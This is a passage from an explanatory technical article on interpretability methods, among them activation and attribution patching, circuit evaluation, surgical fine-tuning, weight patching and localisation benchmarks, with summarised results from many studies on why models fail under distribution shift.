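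A component can have a high R even when its own weights are not at fault. In model A, the checkout model whose first layer adds the bag's weight to the fruit's, restoring the first layer's output gives an R of 1. Restoring the second layer's output also gives an R of 1, although no change to that layer alone could repair the model. In a plain chain of layers, restoring the entire output of any layer gives an R of 1, because that output determines everything that follows. Patching helps to locate a failure only when it restores just part of what the later layers receive, such as the output of one neuron or one attention head.

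### Pairs, controls and a cheaper estimate

The two inputs should differ only in the shift. If the saved activation comes from a different pear, the patch also carries over that pear's size and position, and if it comes from an apple, the patch may carry over the answer "apple". With text, the tokens also have to line up. In experiments on pretrained language models, Garg and Beck (2026, *Spontaneous Context Restoration*) could patch prompts with replaced or misspelled words but not prompts with deleted words, because a deletion moves every token after it.

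A good R also needs a control, because restoring any 64 neurons might help as much as restoring the chosen 64. The usual control is to restore the same number of other neurons in the same layer, with changes of about the same size. It also helps to choose the components on one set of inputs and measure R on another, since the best of several thousand candidates will look good partly by chance.

Testing every neuron this way is slow. A vision transformer with 12 MLPs of 3,072 neurons each would need 36,864 patched runs for every pair of photographs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each activation:

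estimated effect = (ordinary activation − shifted activation) × slope.

For the three neurons above, the estimate is exact because the margin is a weighted sum. It can be badly wrong when the relationship is curved. If the score is a² and the patch changes a from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at 0 is 0. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature, which supplies the missing 4 in this example. The estimate can also miss an important component because of attention saturation. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes make almost no difference, even though a large one would. *AtP* (2024) proposes a fix for this, and another for cases where positive and negative effects cancel in the estimate.

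In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. The estimates may be least accurate for prompts that the model gets wrong, which matter most here. Garg and Beck compared straight-line predictions with the true change in the output and found that, by the final layer, the errors were six to eight times larger for those prompts than for ones the model got right.

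Listing what each component adds to the residual stream doesn't replace patching either. Nadaf did this for two reward models, which score other language models' answers during training, and compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027. Estimates of this kind can produce a shortlist of components that still need to be tested by patching.

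### Neurons that follow the noise

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, used attribution patching to shortlist candidates, then tested them. They studied SARMAE, a vision transformer trained on satellite radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the true brightness of each point by a random factor. The model receives 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. Singh and Krishna generated artificial scenes and added speckle, so every noisy image had an exact clean counterpart. They scored each reconstruction by its correlation with the true scene.

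They first looked for neurons that responded clearly more to speckle than to the most similar other pattern. They found 38, and 36 still met this criterion when most of the image was hidden. Nearly all of them were responding to the skewed distribution of brightness values that speckle produces, since they responded just as much when the same values were arranged differently in the image.

Restoring all 36 of these neurons to their clean values made the reconstruction slightly worse, even though they seem the obvious place to repair the model. The table compares this with restoring parts of the first MLP. Restoring a whole MLP had the largest effect in the table. The results come from several sets of scenes.

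| What Singh and Krishna restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 36 speckle-selective neurons, in various layers | −2.5% |
| The whole first MLP | About 80% |
| 64 of its neurons, chosen by attribution patching | 44.7% |
| The 64 of its neurons that speckle moved most | 29.1% |
| 64 of its neurons, chosen at random | 0.2% to 5.1% |

On another set of new scenes, the 64 neurons chosen by attribution recovered 44.1%. None of them is among the 36.

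In deeper layers, restoring neurons chosen by attribution recovered 18.8%, while restoring the same number chosen for selectivity recovered −3.1%. This comparison was needed because only three of the 36 selective neurons are in the first MLP, so restoring them might have failed because most were in the wrong layers. Singh and Krishna also restored the 64 neurons while holding the 36 at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained, so the model can recover the scene without any change in the neurons that follow the noise most closely.

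This is the clearest case where activations respond strongly to a shift but don't cause the failure. Drift is still somewhat useful as a clue, because the neurons that moved most recovered 29.1%, far more than random ones but much less than those chosen for their estimated effect on the output.

A further control showed that the content of the patch mattered as well as its size. Singh and Krishna replaced the 64 activations with clean ones from a different scene, scaled to change the layer's output by as much as the original patch did. Recovery was 44.4% with activations from the matching scene and −20.2% with those from the different scene.

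The 64 neurons seem to work normally. On clean images, replacing their activations with averages lowered the correlation by 0.042, while doing the same to control neurons made almost no difference. The 64 neurons carry information about the scene, and speckle damages that information before it reaches them. Restoring their clean activations supplies what was lost, but this requires a clean image, which nobody would have in practice. When Singh and Krishna trained a corrector to predict the clean activations from the noisy image, recovery fell to 20.6%. Smoothing the noisy image with a simple filter before giving it to the model recovered 47.6%.

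The location also depended on the task and the model. When SARMAE's features were used to classify land cover, restoring the 64 neurons had no clear effect, but restoring the whole first MLP recovered 21.9% of the loss. In a similar model trained on ordinary photographs, restoring the third MLP recovered the most. Singh and Krishna didn't compute recovery for unaltered satellite images, because speckle lowered the correlation there by only about 0.02. R is divided by that drop, so small errors in the scores could change it a great deal.

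### Answers that are readable inside the model

A model's activations sometimes contain the right answer when its output is wrong. The failure may occur because later layers don't use that answer. Two studies tested this explanation and got different results.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined three models that answer yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image. Zhang read the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. In 68% to 91% of each model's errors, at least one middle layer favoured the right answer.

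Zhang then replaced middle-layer activations with those from other questions that the model had answered correctly. If the middle layers controlled the answer, some wrong answers should have flipped. Patching whole layers flipped none of 50 answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and at most one of 50 in InternVL3-8B. Patching single heads in Qwen also had practically no effect. The exception was one head in layer 20 of InternVL3, which flipped 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. Random noise of the same size flipped seven there, so part of the effect may come from disruption alone.

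Zhang concludes that the readable answer doesn't drive the output, but the choice of pairs makes the patching results weaker evidence for this than they appear. To keep a patch from simply supplying the right answer, Zhang took activations only from questions with the opposite correct answer. In a yes/no task, that is the answer the model had wrongly given. If the model had missed a dog and answered "no", the patch came from a question where "no" was right, so there was little reason to expect it to produce a "yes". The patch also overwrote the signal whose influence Zhang was testing.

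Middle layers may lean towards "yes" whatever the image shows, so the answer read from them may not be knowledge about the image either. This would explain why a middle layer favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". It would also explain why adding a middle layer's prediction to LLaVA's final logits corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers for which "yes" had been readable, but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers.

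In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models prompts that pair eight nouns with eight action words, add some random text, and ask for the word that goes with one noun. They trained a linear probe to read the answer from the residual stream. On the questions that the models got wrong, the probe found the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. When they kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question, the probe's reading matched the new noun's word about half the time on average. A general lean towards one word would have produced a match only 12.5% of the time.

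Ravulapalli and colleagues tested the repair on lists of six pairs. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the activation away from its average for the model's word and towards its average for the probe's word. The push was half as long as the activation. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The last three columns show the share of errors repaired by a push towards the probe's word, in a random direction, or towards the correct word.

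| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probe's word | Random | Correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

The column for the correct word helps explain the repair's failures. In DeepSeek-Coder, even a push towards the correct word fixed only 18% of errors, so a perfect probe would not have helped much at that layer. In Qwen2.5-14B, a better probe could have fixed every error. The repair also spoiled between 3% and 36% of the answers that each model had already got right.

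The two studies' results differ but don't contradict each other, because their methods and tasks also differ. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed each activation towards a specific answer read from that same run, while Zhang inserted activations from an unrelated question that supported the wrong answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues also chose the layer for each model using separate errors, and they used an artificial task in which the prompt states the answer. They did not test the repair on images, and Zhang did not test this kind of push inside the model.

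Changing the answer by moving an activation shows that the answer can be controlled from that layer, but not where the failure began. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether models fail because the later layers become less sensitive to the information, and found that this is not the reason. The cause of the errors remains unknown.

### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

Researchers also use patching to find and test circuits. They keep the activations of the proposed components, replace all the others, for example with averages, and check whether the model still performs the task. One might expect a circuit that passes this test to also show where the model fails.

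Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on errors that models make naturally. One task gives GPT-2 small, an early language model, a sentence that names two people and then describes one giving something to the other. The model has to complete it with the recipient's name. It chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers compared a circuit that others had found by hand with circuits from three automated methods. Every circuit chose the same name as the full model on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, each circuit chose the correct name on most of the prompts the model got wrong.

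The gap may arise because errors tend to have narrow margins, so any small change can flip the answer. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, the gap shrank on some other tasks but remained for every circuit on this one. The gap is not inevitable, since one circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers on a task about completing code documentation.

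The missing errors came partly from attention heads that the circuit had left out. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back to the hand-made circuit at particular positions in the sentence, and chose 63 such additions. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

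They then traced 137 of the recovered errors. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given, which changed how later heads selected between the names. Replacing the object with "snack" in the information those heads passed on corrected 107 of the 137 errors. An engineer who had examined only the original circuit would have found the heads that select the name, but not the heads that sometimes cause them to select the wrong one. Engineers can check for this by measuring a circuit's agreement with the model separately on the model's right and wrong answers, and counting a wrong answer as agreement only if the circuit gives the same one.

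### Backups and shared effects

Patching one component at a time can mislead when components depend on each other. Suppose two neurons each output 2 on the ordinary input and 0 on the shifted one, and the score is either the larger or the smaller of the two outputs.

| Score | R, restoring one | R, restoring both | Injecting one shifted value into the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 | No change |
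| Smaller of the two | 0 | 1 | Score falls to 0 |

With the larger value, each neuron is a backup for the other, so injection suggests that neither matters, while restoration suggests that each is responsible for the whole effect. With the smaller value, the neurons share the effect, and restoring either one alone makes it seem irrelevant. Patching in both directions reveals the disagreement between injection and restoration, and restoring both neurons together resolves it.

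Real models have backups too. In the circuit for choosing names, some heads take over when experimenters disable the usual ones. Garg and Beck studied a related kind of repair, in which the damage is in the input. They trained a ten-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Although they trained it only on intact sequences, it often gave the right continuation after they altered some of the numbers. Disabling several heads in one layer, or even all eight, left accuracy close to normal on average. That average is taken across layers, so it could hide one layer that matters more than the others.

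The best place to patch also changed as the repair progressed. In the first layer, restoring an altered position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an unaltered one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the unaltered positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models showed a similar pattern. Patching only the altered positions in a late layer would show almost no effect, because the information had already moved to other positions. Testing every layer and position avoids this problem. To check whether a component takes part in the repair, one can also hold it at its shifted value, as Singh and Krishna did with the speckle-selective neurons.

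Effects that many components share are harder to find, because patching the components one at a time can show no effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that patching one layer at a time recovered an average of 0.28 to 0.30 in Llama models but only 0.10 in a Gemma model that was better at the task. The paper suggests that Gemma spreads the effect over more layers. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches can miss in simple mathematical models. For one kind of connection, they cannot detect 30% of the possible relationships between two components and the output, or 71% with five components. The remedy is again to patch components together. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so researchers usually restore growing groups. Singh and Krishna tried groups of 8 to 256 neurons and chose 64 because it was the smallest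 size that recovered more than half as much as the whole MLP.

### Activations the model would never produce

A patch can also create an activation that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

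This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it is a problem if the unusual activation triggers a part of the network that is normally inactive. In another example from the same paper, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation changes the predicted class as expected. But the whole change comes from a neuron that outputs 0 for every real input of either class, so the model never uses that neuron to tell real inputs of the two classes apart.

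The most direct check is to measure whether the patched activation looks normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the length and direction of changed activations with their natural variation and found both within the usual range. The paper's stronger evidence is that equally unusual changes at other positions in the text did not have the same effect.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason even when the activations look normal. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts but could switch on when a patch pushed later activations out of their usual range. Turning the pathways off revealed which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of distance from normal activations identified these misleading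 patches with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Chance is 0.5, so the misleading patches tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

They instead examine what happens after the patch. They limit each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the margin disappears. This detected the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

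In unmodified models, the test found no sign of hidden pathways behind successful patches that copied a complete activation from a real run. But it flagged about 30% of the successes in one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen used an optimiser to search for a direction that would change the answer, with the most obvious directions excluded. Copying complete activations therefore seems safer than constructing new ones, although the test would have missed nearly all in-range pathways.

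The push in *Legible Failures* is a large, constructed change. Ravulapalli and colleagues' random pushes show that the push's direction matters, but not that the model normally reaches the answer by the same route. Limiting the later neurons to their ordinary ranges during the push would be a way to test this.

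## Finding which weights to change

Restoring an activation corrects only one run of a model, and it requires the ordinary version of the input. A lasting repair has to change the weights. To localise the failure to particular weights, an engineer can retrain one group of layers at a time on a small sample of shifted data, keep the others fixed, and see which group restores the most accuracy.

### Retraining one block at a time

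Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced surgical fine-tuning, which further trains only a few neighbouring layers of an already trained model, in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They divided convolutional networks into three or four blocks and a last layer, then fine-tuned each part separately on labelled images from the shifted distribution, usually 400 to 5,000 of them.

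They sorted the shifts by the stage of processing that seemed most affected. Corruption changes the pixels. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the classes stay the same but contain different subgroups, such as new kinds of vegetable. CIFAR-Flip relabels the same images, so label 0 becomes 9, label 1 becomes 8 and so on. The training data in Waterbirds and CelebA contain a shortcut (the background and the person's gender, respectively) that no longer helps in the shifted data. The table gives percent accuracy on shifted images. Auto-RGN automatically sets a learning rate for each layer.

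| Dataset | Best part to retrain | No retraining | All layers | Best part | Auto-RGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-C | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
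| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

On all seven datasets, retraining the best part of the model beat retraining all of it, although the gains on ImageNet-C and Living-17 were under one point. The same was true of a vision transformer on two natural shifts. For tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), where the lighting differs, retraining only the embedding layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all layers. For satellite images from Africa (FMoW), retraining only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers.

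These advantages shrank with a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). On Camelyon17, retraining the embedding layer then led by only 96.9% to 96.4%, and the model scored 96.2% without retraining. With a larger transformer on FMoW, retraining all layers worked slightly better than retraining any one part.

Adjusting early layers also worked best when the corrupted images had no labels. Lee and colleagues used a method that adjusts the weights to make a model's predictions confident and consistent across altered copies of each image. When the changes accumulated from one ImageNet-C image to the next, adjusting only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while adjusting all the weights reduced it to 1.8%.

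Lee and colleagues tested whether the best part of a network to retrain is the part causing the errors. They added noise to the weights of one part of a network trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained each part in turn.

| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
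| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |

Retraining found the damaged block in the first three cases. When the damage was in the last layer, retraining the third block worked just as well, so a successful repair does not prove that the repaired part was faulty. A real shift damages no weights. The first block of a network that fails on blurred photographs may be doing what it learned to do, and retraining it works because it can learn to compensate for the blur.

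### Why the best layer depends on the shift

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network that computes vᵀφ(Bx), where B and v are the weights of the first and last layers and φ replaces negative numbers with 0. If a shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ undoes the shift exactly. Changing the last layer may not help. For example, suppose B = 1, v = 1 and all training inputs are positive. If the shift multiplies them by −1, the hidden neuron outputs 0 for every input, and no value of v can recover the answer.

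The reverse happens if the inputs stay the same but every correct answer changes sign. Setting v to −1 solves the problem, but if v stays at 1, no change to the first layer can make the output negative.

Retraining the whole network can also be worse than retraining only the right layer. Lee and colleagues prove that full retraining on too few examples can damage what a network has already learned. Suppose a scale has two trays and reports v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the loads on the trays. The original training used only the first tray and left v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. An engineer now retrains the scale on a single example, with 1 kg on the second tray.

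If only the first layer can change, b₂ rises to 1 and the readings for both trays are correct. If v can change too, gradient descent in small steps raises both v and b₂ until their product is 1, at v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. The reading for the new example is then correct, but readings for the first tray are 27% too high. Training on examples from both trays would prevent this, and in the CIFAR-10-C experiments, the advantage of retraining only the first block over full retraining shrank as the number of images grew.

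### Choosing layers by their gradients

Trying every block takes one training run per block. Auto-RGN needs only one run in total. It uses the relative gradient norm,

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖,

where θ is a set of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. A high ratio means that an ordinary step of gradient descent would change the weights by a large share of their current size. Lee and colleagues chose it because layers with relatively large gradients may carry more information about the new task. At each epoch (one pass through the training data), Auto-RGN rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate of each set of weights by the result.

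Suppose a three-layer network has one weight per layer and computes the price of fruit by multiplying its mass in kilograms by 0.5, 2 and 1, which gives £1 per kilogram. The shop raises the price to £1.50 per kilogram, so 2 kg should cost £3, but the network still outputs £2. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is twice the error multiplied by the input and the other two weights.

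| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Size of gradient | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| RGN | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Divided by the largest | 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Auto-RGN would mostly retrain layer 1, although raising any one of the three weights by half would repair the network equally well. In this network, the smallest weight always gets the highest ratio, whatever the new price. In a real layer, the gradient also depends on which inputs activate which neurons, so the ratio can carry information about the shift. It did in the noise experiment, where Auto-RGN gave the highest learning rates to the damaged block.

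Auto-RGN matched or beat full retraining on all seven real datasets, but on six of them it fell short of retraining only the best single part. On CIFAR-Flip it was 6.1 points behind. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests one possible reason. It found that the ranking of layers by gradient size stays largely the same when a network trains on different tasks, so a large gradient may reflect the architecture more than the data. However, dividing gradient size by weight size, which that study did not do, may change the ranking.

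In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) tried to correct a ResNet-18's errors on CIFAR-10 by retraining three of its seven groups of layers, chosen by the size of their gradients on misclassified images. This choice ranked 11th of the 35 possible, a result that a random choice could easily match. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that the criterion worked. The gradients still carried some information. On average, choices that included the top-ranked group corrected 6.2 more errors than they introduced, while the others introduced 1.4 more than they corrected. Retraining the lowest-ranked groups did the most harm, adding as many as 20 errors. The errors were on ordinary images, so the result may not apply to distribution shifts, but few papers on choosing layers include such a complete comparison.

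### Evidence from robots

The link between the type of shift and the part to retrain has since appeared in much larger models. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They retrained one region at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. In all five, changes in appearance moved the vision encoder's weights most, and reworded instructions moved those of the language part most. New objects mainly affected the vision encoder and the part that produces actions.

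How far weights move during a repair is weaker evidence about location than restored accuracy. The weights in a region may move a long way because the region is important for the repair, or because it is poorly suited to it and must change a lot to have any effect. Syed and colleagues call the measure a proxy for how much adaptation a region needs, not a test of causal necessity.

They also predicted the ranking of regions before any retraining, from ten unlabelled observations. Their score combines gradients with a measure of drift based on CKA. They multiply the drift by the output's sensitivity to the region's weights, so that it counts only where it is likely to matter. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.91. On a real robot arm with reworded instructions, selective retraining based on this score succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 for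 full retraining, while training 0.04% as many parameters. In five new scenes, selective retraining succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 to 11 for full retraining.

### Where a fact passes and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best weights to change are those of the components that activation patching identifies as carrying an answer. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers that to 0.001. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, then restores the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns.

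Hase and colleagues also edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

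Part of the explanation is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was also a poor guide for other editing methods and goals whose success varied more, adding at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It added the most, about 3 points, when Hase and colleagues trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, which is the closest of their tasks to repairing a model for shifted inputs.

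These results are compatible with surgical fine-tuning, in which Lee and colleagues changed each block and measured directly which change worked best. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, but that tracing activations does not predict which layer is best to change. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Restoring the correct value in one layer's output can fix a model's answer even when the error is stored in another layer, and an engineer may have a choice of which layer to change. Suppose layer 1 of the checkout's model looks up a fruit's price, layer 2 passes on the price and the fruit's name, and layer 3 multiplies the price by the weight. Layer 1 has stored £3 for pears instead of £2. Restoring the correct price in layer 2's output fixes the bill, although layer 2 stores no prices. An engineer could correct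 the stored price in layer 1 or retrain layer 3 to take a third off the price of pears.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weights that produce a behaviour. The method needs two models with the same architecture: a base model, and a specialised model that has had extra training and shows the behaviour more strongly. It copies one component's weights from the specialised model into the base model and gives both models the same input. It then calculates recovery as in activation patching, with the base model replacing the shifted run and the specialised model replacing the ordinary run.

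Copying weights gives a different result from activation patching in model A, whose first layer wrongly adds the weight of the bag. Suppose an engineer has repaired a copy of the model by changing only that layer. Copying either layer's activations from the repaired model into model A corrects the output. Copying a layer's weights corrects it only for the first layer, because the second layer's weights are the same in both models.

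Sun and colleagues applied this to language models before and after instruction training, on six instructions such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. They scored each patch by how far it moved an internal activation in the direction associated with following the instruction. For capitals, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two lists.

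Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Copying the weights of the early neurons restored much more, which suggests that the heads collect and pass on a signal that the early neurons help create. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average, about 35% of those neurons were also on the weight-patching list.

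Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for a model with three billion parameters and 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient estimate took under 30 seconds for either, but its top 1,000 neurons included only 80% of the right ones for the smaller model and 49% for the larger.

Weight patching would be hard to use on a new failure because it requires a model that already behaves correctly. It also finds where training happened to make the difference. For example, model B keeps the fruit and the bag separate until its second layer, and engineers can repair it in either layer. Weight patching would identify whichever layer they had changed.

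### Locations that go out of date

Retraining can also change which parts of a model produce a behaviour that an engineer has already located. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly extracted circuits from two language models during fine-tuning and measured how much the effect of each connection changed. Connections involving attention generally changed more than those involving MLPs. Circuits changed even for examples that the model answered with 100% accuracy before fine-tuning.

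To see whether this matters for repair, they located 800 weight matrices important for a task and trained only those. They compared this with training all the weights and with training 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, training either set of 800 worked better than full training, but the located matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. An engineer who compared the located set only with full training would have credited localisation for a benefit that came from training fewer weights.

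Chen and colleagues argue that locations last longer for factual knowledge, which depends more on MLPs. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, it lost the ability to answer 73.6% of questions with located matrices and 71.6% with random ones. For a task about repeating patterns in text, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. Using located matrices gave a larger advantage for factual knowledge, as expected, but that advantage was only two points.

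When Chen and colleagues repeated the training from the start, locations taken from a fully trained model worked considerably better. This supports the explanation that the original locations were out of date, but using these locations saves no effort, since the engineer has to train the whole model first. Locations based on gradients moved less than most others. Auto-RGN also recalculates its ratios at every epoch, which further protects it against outdated locations. Whole blocks may be more stable than single matrices, since a behaviour can move between attention heads without leaving the block, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

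## Building test cases in which the responsible part is known

Localising methods often disagree. For example, activation patching and weight patching identified largely different components as responsible for following the instruction to write in capitals. The two methods may have measured different things, or one of them may have been wrong. To find out, researchers need a model in which the components responsible for some behaviour are already known.

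*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) explains that using one trusted localising method's results as the answer key is circular, because it measures only whether two methods agree. If both methods favour layers with small weights, as the gradient ratio did in the fruit-price example, they would pick the same layer every time and score perfectly against each other, wherever the fault was.

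Circuits that researchers worked out by hand don't reliably show which part of a model is responsible for a behaviour either. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these circuits don't fully reproduce the model's behaviour, so they may not be the ones the model uses. Successful edits don't identify the responsible part, because Hase and colleagues found that an edit can work in many layers. The remaining option is for experimenters to build the behaviour into a known part of the model themselves.

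### Training a model to follow a known circuit

One way to know a model's circuit is to write the model by hand. The tool Tracr turns a short program into a working transformer, but most of the transformer's weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on it might not work on an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow such programs.

They assign each step of the program to a particular attention head or MLP. During training, they give the program and the transformer the same two inputs, a base and a source. In both, they replace the result of one step on the base input with its result on the source input, then penalise any difference between the transformer's output and the program's.

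This is not quite enough, because nodes outside the intended circuit can still affect the output. Suppose the program has a single step that computes 3x + 2, and the transformer adds up the outputs of three nodes. Node 1 outputs 3x + 2 as planned, node 2 outputs x and node 3 outputs −x. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, patching node 1 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program. But patching node 2, which is not supposed to be part of the circuit, changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

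Gupta and colleagues solve this by also patching the unassigned components during training and penalising any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main models until, on every validation input, patching an assigned component changed the output just as the program predicted and patching any other component left it the same. When they trained without the penalty, unassigned components often affected the output.

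The full collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for choosing names. These models resemble normally trained transformers more than the transformers Tracr produces do. In one comparison, the weights of an MLP had nearly the same distribution as in a normally trained model. In another, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, a circuit-finding method that tests connections by intervening on them, and removed every component it rejected. The effect on accuracy was closer to that seen in normally trained models than the effect in Tracr's transformers was.

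ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, although the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand. But the gradients in the new models were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the models to pass both tests perfectly. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, so the ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. A form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points did not have this problem and did about as well as ACDC.

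A more serious limitation for studying distribution shift is that training makes the models' unassigned components irrelevant only for inputs like those in training. On shifted inputs, these components may affect the output, which would make the answer key wrong. Anyone who uses such a model to study failures under shift should repeat both tests on the shifted inputs.

### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

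In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia start from existing language models. Their INJ (injection) benchmark uses 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they take a fresh copy of a model, choose 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and train only the weights that carry those neurons' output until the model can recite the sentence almost perfectly.

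A localising method then receives the model and the sentence, and selects a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. Recall is the share of the planted neurons that it selects. GPT2-XL has 307,200 such neurons, so planting in 0.1% of them uses about 307. The best method found about 146 of the planted neurons, a recall of 47.5%, when it selected 0.1% of the neurons in each layer. A random selection of the same size would usually contain none or one.

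Chang and colleagues created the DEL (deletion) benchmark to test whether a method works on text that a model memorised during its original training, which INJ can't show. They didn't need to know in advance which neurons were responsible. They collected passages that a model could continue almost word for word, switched off the neurons that a method selected for one passage, and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that passage and on the others. They did not retrain the selected neurons, because retraining can succeed even when the method selects the wrong ones.

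The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the INJ columns, each method selected the same share of neurons as the experimenters had planted. For the DEL columns, the experimenters switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

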